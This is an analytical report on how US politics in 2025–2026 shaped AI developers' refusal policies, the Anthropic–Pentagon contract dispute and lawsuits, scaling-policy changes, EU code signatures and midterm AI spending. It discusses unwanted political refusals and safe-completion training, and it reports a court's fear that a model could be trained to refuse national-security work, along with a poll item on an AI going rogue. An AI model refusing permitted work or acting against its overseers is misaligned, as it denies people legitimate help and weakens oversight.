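Developers had good reasons to reduce political refusals even without pressure from Washington. Users of every party dislike a chatbot that lectures them or turns down a harmless request, and OpenAI's staff noticed unwanted refusals within months of ChatGPT's release. Competition also discourages refusals, because a user who gets one can try another chatbot within seconds. xAI advertised Grok's willingness to answer, and Meta compared Llama 4's political lean with Grok's when it announced the model.

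Training methods have improved too. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training GPT-5 to focus on whether its answer would be safe rather than whether the question sounds dangerous. The model can explain how a disease spreads but leave out steps that would help someone make the disease worse. This should reduce unnecessary refusals on all subjects, including many that have drawn no complaints from politicians.

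Better training should reduce mistaken refusals on all topics, while political pressure should mainly affect political topics, and do so soon after an election or a threat. Meta's figures fit the political explanation fairly well, since they concern contested topics and followed Zuckerberg's apology. But a company worried about losing customers to Grok would have focused on the same topics. Timing alone can't distinguish political pressure from competition, because Musk was both a competitor and one of Trump's closest allies in early 2025.

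The July order can't have started AI companies' work on political neutrality, because OpenAI's policy, Meta's new model and Anthropic's first bias reports all came before it. Stray and colleagues write that companies reacted to the order by tuning their models against neutrality tests. The order may have sped up work they had already begun, or they may have anticipated what the new administration wanted.

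The ratings below concern only whether political pressure caused each change, not whether the change was a good idea.

| Change | Effect | Main rival explanation | Evidence of a political cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, February 2025 | Fewer limits on controversial subjects | Users' complaints about refusals | Weak: the timing fits, but OpenAI denied it |
| Anthropic's bias reports, from February 2025 | Regular tests; no clear effect on refusals | Earlier work on even-handedness | Weak: they began before the order |
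| Llama 4, April 2025 | Refusals on contested topics fell from 7% to under 2% | Competition, better training | Moderate: political topics, soon after Zuckerberg's apology |
| Grok, July 2025 | Answers moved right on some tests | None needed for the change Musk promised | Strong, but the pressure came from the owner |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | More refusals to state political preferences | A general policy against giving opinions | Weak |
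| OpenAI's bias test, October 2025 | 30% less measured bias | Research already under way | Weak to moderate: it followed the order |
| Filters on biological weapons, May and July 2025 | More refusals | More capable models | None |
| Fable 5's new filter, June 2026 | More refusals, including harmless ones | The security flaw itself | Strong for government pressure, none for complaints about censorship |
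| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Less skill at hacking | Moonshot's stated worry about misuse | None from American parties |

Better evidence would come from outsiders who asked each new model the same political and biological questions for several years. The companies change their own tests too often to provide this evidence. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* tracked refusals from outside the companies, but only from July to September 2025, after OpenAI and Meta had changed their policies.

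## Has politics changed how developers test, release and restrict their models?

Outsiders can test what a chatbot refuses, but few see how a company decides what customers may do with a model, or when to stop building a more powerful one. The best evidence comes from a legal dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, which barred the company from government work in February 2026 after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use. The lawsuits revealed emails and memos that both sides would normally have kept private.

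### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials also gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

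The military's version of Claude had looser rules than the public one. Users could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without human involvement.

These rules were contract terms that no software filter enforced. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and the monitoring software could give a prompt a risk score but couldn't block it. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, had described stronger software that could refuse requests, but the court treated it as undisputed that the software couldn't block them. The Pentagon could therefore have broken the rules without Anthropic's knowledge, which suggests that the dispute was largely about who had the right to set them.

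In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He defended this limit as a protection for liberty, which critics often say AI safeguards threaten. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but objected to them for now because current models were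 too unreliable to control them.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also had a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they can't remove the head of Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If so, an officer in the middle of an operation might have had to wait for the company's answer. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any role in operations beyond its usage rules.

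### From a deadline to a ban

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

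Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump wrote that he would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how the military fights. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and banned military contractors from doing any business with it.

Until then, "woke AI" had mostly meant models too careful about race, gender or Trump. Trump was now using "woke" for limits on using AI for weapons and surveillance, which are unrelated to offensive or biased output. The limits hadn't changed since the Pentagon signed the agreement seven months earlier, under the same president and defence secretary.

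Congress created the supply chain label in 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage by an adversary. According to Amodei, no administration had applied it to an American company before. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March and was narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the label covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected. A week later, Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both statements can be true, because nervous customers may leave even if the label doesn't cover their use of Claude.

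Michael wrote the memo justifying the designation, in which he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation and complained that the company had become hostile in the press. But on the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The email makes it hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

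### What other developers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of Trump's ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The company also said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

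The contract gave the Pentagon more freedom than that list suggests. It allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract would hold the Pentagon to the rules as they stood that day, even if they later changed. According to thezvi, almost every legal opinion on the subject contradicted this.

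On 2 March OpenAI announced extra wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group ARI, thought this was an improvement if the Pentagon acted in good faith, but that a hostile government lawyer could get around it. Federal intelligence law gives "surveillance" a narrow technical meaning, close to intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that searching purchased location records isn't surveillance. A single search for everyone who visited a particular mosque and then booked a flight might not count as "tracking" or "monitoring" either, since both words suggest ongoing activity.

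OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It would supply the models only through the cloud, run the safety filters itself and keep security-cleared staff involved. If this works as OpenAI describes, it could protect the limits better than Anthropic's contract did, because OpenAI could detect a breach. But the Pentagon, which had demanded access for every lawful purpose, would also have to accept that the software blocks some of its requests.

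Google agreed to more permissive terms in April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that it accepted all lawful use and reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. In February, however, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google gave up some control over how the military used Gemini, but it could still choose which projects to work on.

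By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted "any lawful use". A July letter on Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren's website complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about guardrails in these contracts (Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't say exactly how much protection was lost when the military changed suppliers.

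### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two supply chain laws against it. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy from whomever it liked, but not that it could try to cripple a supplier for speaking out. She also found that the Pentagon had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic had no way to change or switch off a model once the military had installed it.

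The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, sided with the Pentagon on the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse some national security work. This fear is harder to dismiss than the fear of remote sabotage, because Anthropic does train its models to refuse some requests, and each new version comes with whatever training the company has given it.

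The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Two weeks earlier, Vincent (2026) had reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move of classified work to other models was almost complete.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, Vincent later reported in DefenseScoop. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive. The court had not decided when he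 wrote on 20 November.

The judges didn't divide neatly by party. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit's majority, but another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Karen Henderson, who dissented. Anthropic's supporters in court were even more mixed, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI plan. Many of them would disagree about whether Anthropic's limits were wise but agree that the government shouldn't punish a company for having them.

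### A dispute about politics or about control?

The Pentagon might have made its original demand under either party, because military buyers don't like a supplier telling them what to do with something they have bought. On 9 January Hegseth had ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, whoever the supplier was. But his memo put the order under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", so he may also have seen the question in ideological terms.

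The punishment is much harder to explain without politics. The Pentagon could have just ended the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Instead, Trump cut Anthropic off even from agencies that had nothing to do with weapons, such as the one that oversees housing finance. He and Hegseth gave ideological reasons. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei blamed the company's failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up the two limits. Amodei was not a neutral observer, and Lin's finding was narrower. She thought officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them in public, which an administration of either party might do.

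The hostility also had limits. In March, officials called Anthropic a national security threat. But after the company announced its hacking model, Mythos, in April, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it, according to news reports in the court record. Senior White House officials also talked with Amodei about working together, evidently because they found the model so useful.

Anthropic kept its limits even though it stood to lose the Pentagon's money and perhaps a lot of private business. Politics therefore didn't change the company's rule, but the Pentagon could still avoid it by changing suppliers. Some rivals, having seen what happened to Anthropic, may have accepted looser terms out of fear. But they also had a commercial reason to want the work, and xAI's contract came before the ban, so fear can't explain every agreement.

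### Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic gave up a different safeguard. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. A new version no longer committed Anthropic to stop if other developers didn't.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He thought one-sided promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on its models' risks. It would still consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought there was a significant risk of catastrophe.

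There is little reason beyond its date to connect this decision with the Pentagon's threat. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to remove limits on how the military used Claude, and the promise to pause was unrelated to those limits. Two days later, Amodei refused to remove them. Anthropic must also have started rewriting such a long policy well before the meeting.

Politics may have had a more gradual effect. Anthropic had hoped that governments would turn promises like this one into rules for every developer. When it announced the change, it noted that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that Washington had made little progress on safety. A company can keep such a promise alone for a year or two if it expects a law to bind its rivals soon, but by 2026 Anthropic had little reason to expect such a law.

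Competition is still the better explanation. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI got on far better with the Trump administration than Anthropic did, so the two companies were unlikely to be responding to the same political threat, but they did have the same competitors.

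Critics doubt that the old promise was worth much if Anthropic could drop it once it became expensive. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the main complaint is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and "accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster and presumably dislike Anthropic for other reasons.

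Kaplan's argument about competitors is the natural reply, and Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with it. Someone can sincerely think that a pause would be good if every company joined and useless if only one did. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The argument against pausing alone was just as good then, although the company would have lost much less by pausing.

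### Who signed Europe's code

Developers are easier to compare when they all face the same rule, as they did in Europe. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies could sign to show how they would meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and covers much the same dangers as the companies' own policies, such as biological weapons and loss of control.

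Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far. Meta didn't sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, even though Vice President Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris that February and all four had good reasons to stay friendly with the administration. They probably signed because they wanted to sell in Europe without arguing with regulators over every model. If developers were mainly trying to please Washington, we would expect more of them to have refused.

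Meta's refusal to sign fits a political explanation better. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accused Europe of "institutionalizing censorship" and promised to work with Trump to push back against foreign governments. But Meta had already been fighting European regulators over privacy and competition for years. It also published the weights of its Llama models, which makes it harder to track how people use them. Publishing weights can't be the whole explanation, since the French company Mistral does so too and signed.

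xAI's choice is the most interesting because its owner, Elon Musk, had done so much to make "woke AI" a political complaint. If the word "safety" had been the problem, xAI should have rejected the safety chapter first. It accepted that one and refused the chapters that could restrict its training data or make it disclose more about its models. This looks more like a business calculation than a political one, though it also matches Musk's long-standing worry about catastrophe.

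Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an imperfect measure of a company's safeguards. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show regulators in some other way that it complies. Meta's refusal to sign therefore doesn't show whether it has done less testing than Google, which signed.

### Safeguards that lasted

Several safeguards spread while politicians were attacking "AI safety". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks for measuring and responding to severe risks. Meta published its framework and xAI published a draft in February 2025, only weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Both companies could have used the political shift as an excuse to break their promise.

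The laws in California and New York have made it harder for the largest developers to stop publishing frameworks, though a published framework can still be weak, as the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic show. Democratic-controlled legislatures wrote these laws, so in this case politics helped the safeguard. The laws have probably changed companies' behaviour only modestly so far, because the companies had already promised much of what the laws require.

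Voluntary testing with the American government also continued. Anthropic kept cooperating during its legal fight with the Pentagon. It briefed senior officials from several agencies on Mythos before it let anyone outside the company use the model, according to the district court. Both sides wanted to know what such a capable hacking model could do.

The clearest changes to model releases came in June 2026, when a Commerce Department letter forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process" in place of one-off decisions, PYMNTS reported. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, blamed the confusion on officials who had dismissed the risks and so had never hired the experts they now needed. He said the result was "an almost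 complete moratorium" on new releases, but within two weeks both models were on their way to general release.

If Khan is right, officials didn't prepare for testing because they regarded it as the other party's idea, and they had only blunt tools when a dangerous model arrived. But the administration had kept the government's testing institute, so it wasn't completely unprepared. Officials of any party might also have struggled to write careful rules within two months of Mythos.

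### What companies don't say

Companies rarely admit to changing a safety policy for political reasons. An executive who weakens a limit to please the White House will probably tell the public that it was outdated, and one who keeps a limit to please staff or customers will probably call it a matter of principle. Because such explanations are sometimes true, it is hard to tell when they are false.

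The cases that become public are not a fair sample. We know about Anthropic's two limits because the company refused to remove them, lost its government work and sued. If it had given in quietly in December, the public might never have learned that the Pentagon had asked it to remove them. Studying only open disputes therefore makes developers look braver than they are. But critics can also attribute almost any change to politics, because some politician has usually complained about something similar a few months earlier.

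Companies that are afraid to ask the government what the rules are are unlikely to announce that the rules have changed their behaviour. In June 2026, industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of asking the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them. An adviser who works with leading developers compared it to "walking on eggshells".

In the table, "directly tied" means that a law, an official order or a government request links the change to politics or government pressure. "Plausibly tied" means that the timing or the company's own words fit a political cause, but another cause would also explain the change. Government pressure isn't always partisan, so the last column distinguishes partisan from nonpartisan pressure where it matters.

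| Change | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on Claude, February 2026 | Directly tied | Trump and Hegseth gave ideological reasons, although the appeals court accepted a security reason for the Pentagon's label |
| Anthropic's refusal to drop its two military limits | Better explained otherwise | The limits were older than the dispute, and keeping them cost the company business |
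| "Lawful use" terms at OpenAI, Google and xAI | Plausibly tied | The Pentagon demanded such terms from everyone, but the contracts were also worth having |
| End of Anthropic's promise to pause alone, February 2026 | Plausibly tied | Anthropic mentioned the mood in Washington, but competition is the stronger explanation |
| Meta's refusal to sign the EU code, 2025 | Plausibly tied | Zuckerberg had promised to oppose foreign rules with Trump, but Meta's disputes with Europe are older |
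| xAI's signature on the safety chapter only, 2025 | Better explained otherwise | It rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency, not the one on safety |
| Full signatures by five large American developers, 2025 | Better explained otherwise | They wanted to avoid legal trouble in Europe |
| Safety frameworks from Meta and xAI, February 2025 | Better explained otherwise | Both had promised them in Seoul in 2024 |
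| Safety disclosures in California and New York | Directly tied | Democratic legislatures required them, though developers had already promised much of the content |
| Continued testing with the US government | Better explained otherwise | Models became more capable, and both administrations wanted the results |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Directly tied | The government asked for it, but there is little sign of a partisan motive |

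## Can a safety measure keep support from both parties?

Most Democratic and Republican voters support export controls and government testing of AI models, but a similar agreement on climate change disappeared within about a decade. People who want more AI safeguards disagree about how to respond to this risk. Some would recruit advocates in both parties and stay out of every other political argument, while others would present safeguards as national security or child protection measures. A third group wants to pass what it can before many voters care, and a fourth would let AI safety become a Democratic issue and help Democrats win on it.

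### Champions in both parties

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* begins with an astronomer who finds an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting Earth. She warns Congress and goes on television, and between appearances she tweets about zoning reform. People start to wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid, even though she may be right about zoning.

The essayist accepts that AI safety can't stay out of politics, because the movement asks governments to license models and sign treaties, but advises advocates to take only the political positions that their goal requires. Safety organisations shouldn't endorse anyone, except perhaps over AI safety itself, and staff with public roles should keep quiet about their other causes. Advocates should also look for champions on the left and the right, because hostile industries will keep trying to make the issue partisan.

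There is little evidence for the advice to stay quiet about other causes, though it sounds sensible. The essay blames climate activists for commenting on everything, whereas research on climate opinion points mainly to party leaders and dislike of the proposed remedies. Staying silent about issues such as zoning wouldn't remove either of those causes. One reader offered a counterexample in Richard Stallman, a free software campaigner who posts about dozens of subjects and still makes it clear that he takes climate change seriously. The essayist replied that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own cause.

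There is better evidence about the effect of prominent supporters. When prominent Republicans endorsed the Covid-19 vaccines, unvaccinated Republicans became slightly more willing to get one. A related study, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), tested how people react when someone holds an opinion that doesn't match their own party.

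In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue, wrote down their view of it and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to represent the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant. Afterwards, they measured how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, and how far apart they thought the parties were on the issue. Before the conversation, both gaps averaged just under 50 points on 100-point scales.

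| Chatbot | Change in the warmth gap | Change in perceived distance between the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points | −9.6 points |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points | −4.6 points |

The changes are relative to people whose own party's chatbot agreed with them. Perceived distance is close to political coding, so the experiment suggests that an unexpected ally can weaken the association between a party and a position.

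But participants didn't change their own views on the issue, and nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later. A Republican senator trying to win over doubtful Republican voters is most like the chatbot that represented a participant's own party but disagreed with the participant. Among Republicans, that chatbot had no statistically significant effect on either measure. The senator might do more to convince worried Democrats that Republicans care too.

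The results may not transfer well to AI safeguards. The study used a chatbot that represented Republicans in general, and participants discussed subjects they already cared about, most often the economy. People have weaker opinions on frontier models, so a politician they have trusted for years could change their minds more. That politician could also repeat the message, which Kim and colleagues expect would be necessary for lasting change.

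### Security and child protection

A senator who would never vote for "AI safety" may still vote to stop foreign hackers or to protect children from a manipulative chatbot. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) identifies protecting children as the position with "overwhelming" support in both parties.

A survey for the Institute for Family Studies included almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample and in larger samples from five Republican states and Michigan. Respondents saw statements by five public figures in random order, without the speakers' names.

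| Who made the statement | Main point | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must cultivate "moral discernment" | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against "the working man" and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Faster scientific progress will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser | Remove red tape and help American companies win | 35% |
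| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Because the test removed the names, it compares only the messages and can't show whether a pope or a Republican senator is a persuasive messenger. Some messages are also easier to reject than others. Hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, and a person can agree with the pope without wanting any law. Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created is extreme. Hawley's result is more informative because his statement is just as extreme in the other direction, and the share of voters who agreed with it was 12 points higher.

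The survey also asked when AI companies should face major fines. About 70% of voters supported fines if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, about 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters seem to take catastrophic risks as seriously as harm to children, so advocates may not need to present catastrophic-risk safeguards as child protection. But a fine comes after the damage, and people who support fines might still oppose compulsory testing before release.

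In a separate experiment, Toscano and Stone randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked people whether they would be more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican-leaning voters were fairly neutral about preemption nationally, but those in the 17 states where Trump did best were less likely to vote for Republican candidates who supported it. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but people who say they would switch votes may not do so.

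The sponsor has campaigned against preemption, and the researchers chose the five quotations, though they tried to word the questions neutrally and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the industry. The public summary, the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, overstates the results by calling rapid AI development "a political loser for Republicans". On faster permits for data centre power, the full results show at most very small losses for Republican candidates in Republican states.

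There is less evidence that the language of security persuades Republican voters. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Republicans supported national security tests about as much as a review like the one for new drugs, while Democrats supported the tests less than the review. Security may matter more to politicians, who kept the government's testing institute after "safety" was dropped from its name and who agree across party lines about chip exports to China.

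Presenting a measure differently can also change what it does. Idaho's bill on risk scores passed unanimously, but without its bias test. President Trump's June 2026 order covers only hacking ability, so it wouldn't apply to a model that is dangerous only in biology. A law about children's chatbots might be popular, but it wouldn't cover such a model either.

### Acting before many voters care

Some safety advocates expect AI to become partisan as soon as enough voters care about it, whatever campaigners do, because American elections turn every prominent subject into a choice between two parties. They conclude that advocates should keep AI out of the headlines for as long as they can and pass laws in the meantime. Congress often passes bills with votes from both parties when few people are watching, a pattern some commentators call "Secret Congress".

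The parties may not have much time left to negotiate safety measures quietly. In a November 2026 exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But even more voters cited other issues, such as corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. The question also combined AI with data centres, which are more visible to the public than tests of frontier models. Those tests may still be obscure enough for the parties to negotiate over them quietly.

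Opponents of safeguards can work quietly too, as House Republicans did when they put the moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it after governors and others drew attention to it, so publicity protected the safeguards in that case. Export controls are now going through Congress similarly, as additions to the defence bill. Low attention probably helps companies more than safety groups, because a company can pay lobbyists to follow a bill that no voter has heard of.

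Advocates also can't control how much attention AI gets. One researcher's resignation in September, followed by warnings from chief executives, made AI a central issue in national politics. People who believe that AI could soon kill everyone will find it hard to stay quiet to help win a committee vote.

### Letting Democrats own the issue

Other advocates think the parties have already chosen sides on AI. AI investors are close to Trump, and people who distrust big companies and like regulation are mostly on the left. They argue that if the safety movement keeps its distance from the left, some other movement will lead the opposition to AI without it.

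A reader replied to *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* by arguing that safety-minded people avoided the left and joined AI companies, which ended up racing one another. The reader thought that in a left-wing movement they would have been warier of the profit motive and would have worked against AI from the outside. The essayist answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which contradicts the safety movement's main premise, and that advocates will need Republicans because Republicans hold power until at least 2028.

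Both views are partly right. Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence shows that some of the left takes the technology very seriously, and by 2026 Democratic voters were more worried about AI than Republicans were. The California and New York laws are the best evidence for relying on one party, although Democratic governors weakened both laws.

Democrats can't pass federal AI laws alone even with their new majorities, so relying on one party means waiting until at least 2029. That is too late for someone who expects dangerous models within two years, but someone who expects them in fifteen might prefer a strong law later to a weak compromise now. A safeguard backed by only one party can also be revoked when the other takes power, as Biden's executive order was, though a law is much harder to repeal than an order.

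### What the midterms tested

The 2026 midterm elections were a rough test of these strategies, because groups with opposing views of AI spent heavily on candidates. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, according to the 6 November count that Gage uses. Of this, $27.9 million came from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger safeguards.

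*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That figure comes from a different tracker, which presumably counts different groups. The groups' last reports on the election were due on 3 December, so neither count is final.

Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, tried to build support in both parties. It has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, and Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, the Tech Right's network, which wants light regulation and also has an arm for each party. The table shows both networks' results in November, excluding Leading the Future's races in safe seats.

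| Network and party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | None |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz | None |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | None | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |

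These results match the candidates' parties almost perfectly and have hardly any relation to who backed them. In one Florida district, Public First spent about $857,000 on Singer, the Republican, and Leading the Future spent roughly a third as much on Moskowitz, the Democrat, who won by 5 points. Ricketts is the exception, but his result tells us little about Public First, because the network spent about $274,000 on him while cryptocurrency super PACs spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

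Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, as Gage notes, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Suppose a Republican would normally win a district by 4 points, but a national swing moves every district 8 points towards the Democrats. He would now lose by 4. If a safety group's advertisements win back 1 point, he loses by 3, and the group records a defeat even though its advertisements helped him. A Democrat who would normally lose by 4 points wins with or without help, and whoever paid for her advertisements can take credit for the win.

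To measure the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare these candidates with similar ones whom no AI group supported. This would be difficult because the groups chose whom to help and may have looked for candidates who were already likely to win, which would raise their success rate even if the money had no effect. White shows that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

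We would still learn little about AI as a campaign issue from such a comparison. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Public First and Leading the Future spent over $50 million between them, but that their advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI. Perhaps the groups found that other subjects moved voters more. A candidate who won with their help had not necessarily persuaded voters about AI safety.

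Two other groups did campaign openly on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked six Republicans, and Guardrails Alliance, which teachers' unions and some AI workers fund, attacked five candidates. One Republican was on both lists, and all ten people attacked lost. These results are weaker evidence for making AI a Democratic issue than they seem, because a Democratic wave could explain every defeat except that of Jimmy Gomez of California, the only Democrat attacked.

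The Senate race in Michigan fits the same pattern. The Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted a new federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence, and Guardrails Alliance supported him. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had called for slower AI development in September, but an industry-friendly group supported him too. Rogers lost, but so did many Republicans who had never mentioned AI.

A primary avoids the problem of a wave election because the candidates belong to the same party. In June, Public First spent about $15 million to help Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, win a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The industry's money may have helped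 defeat Bores, but it didn't get an opponent of safeguards nominated.

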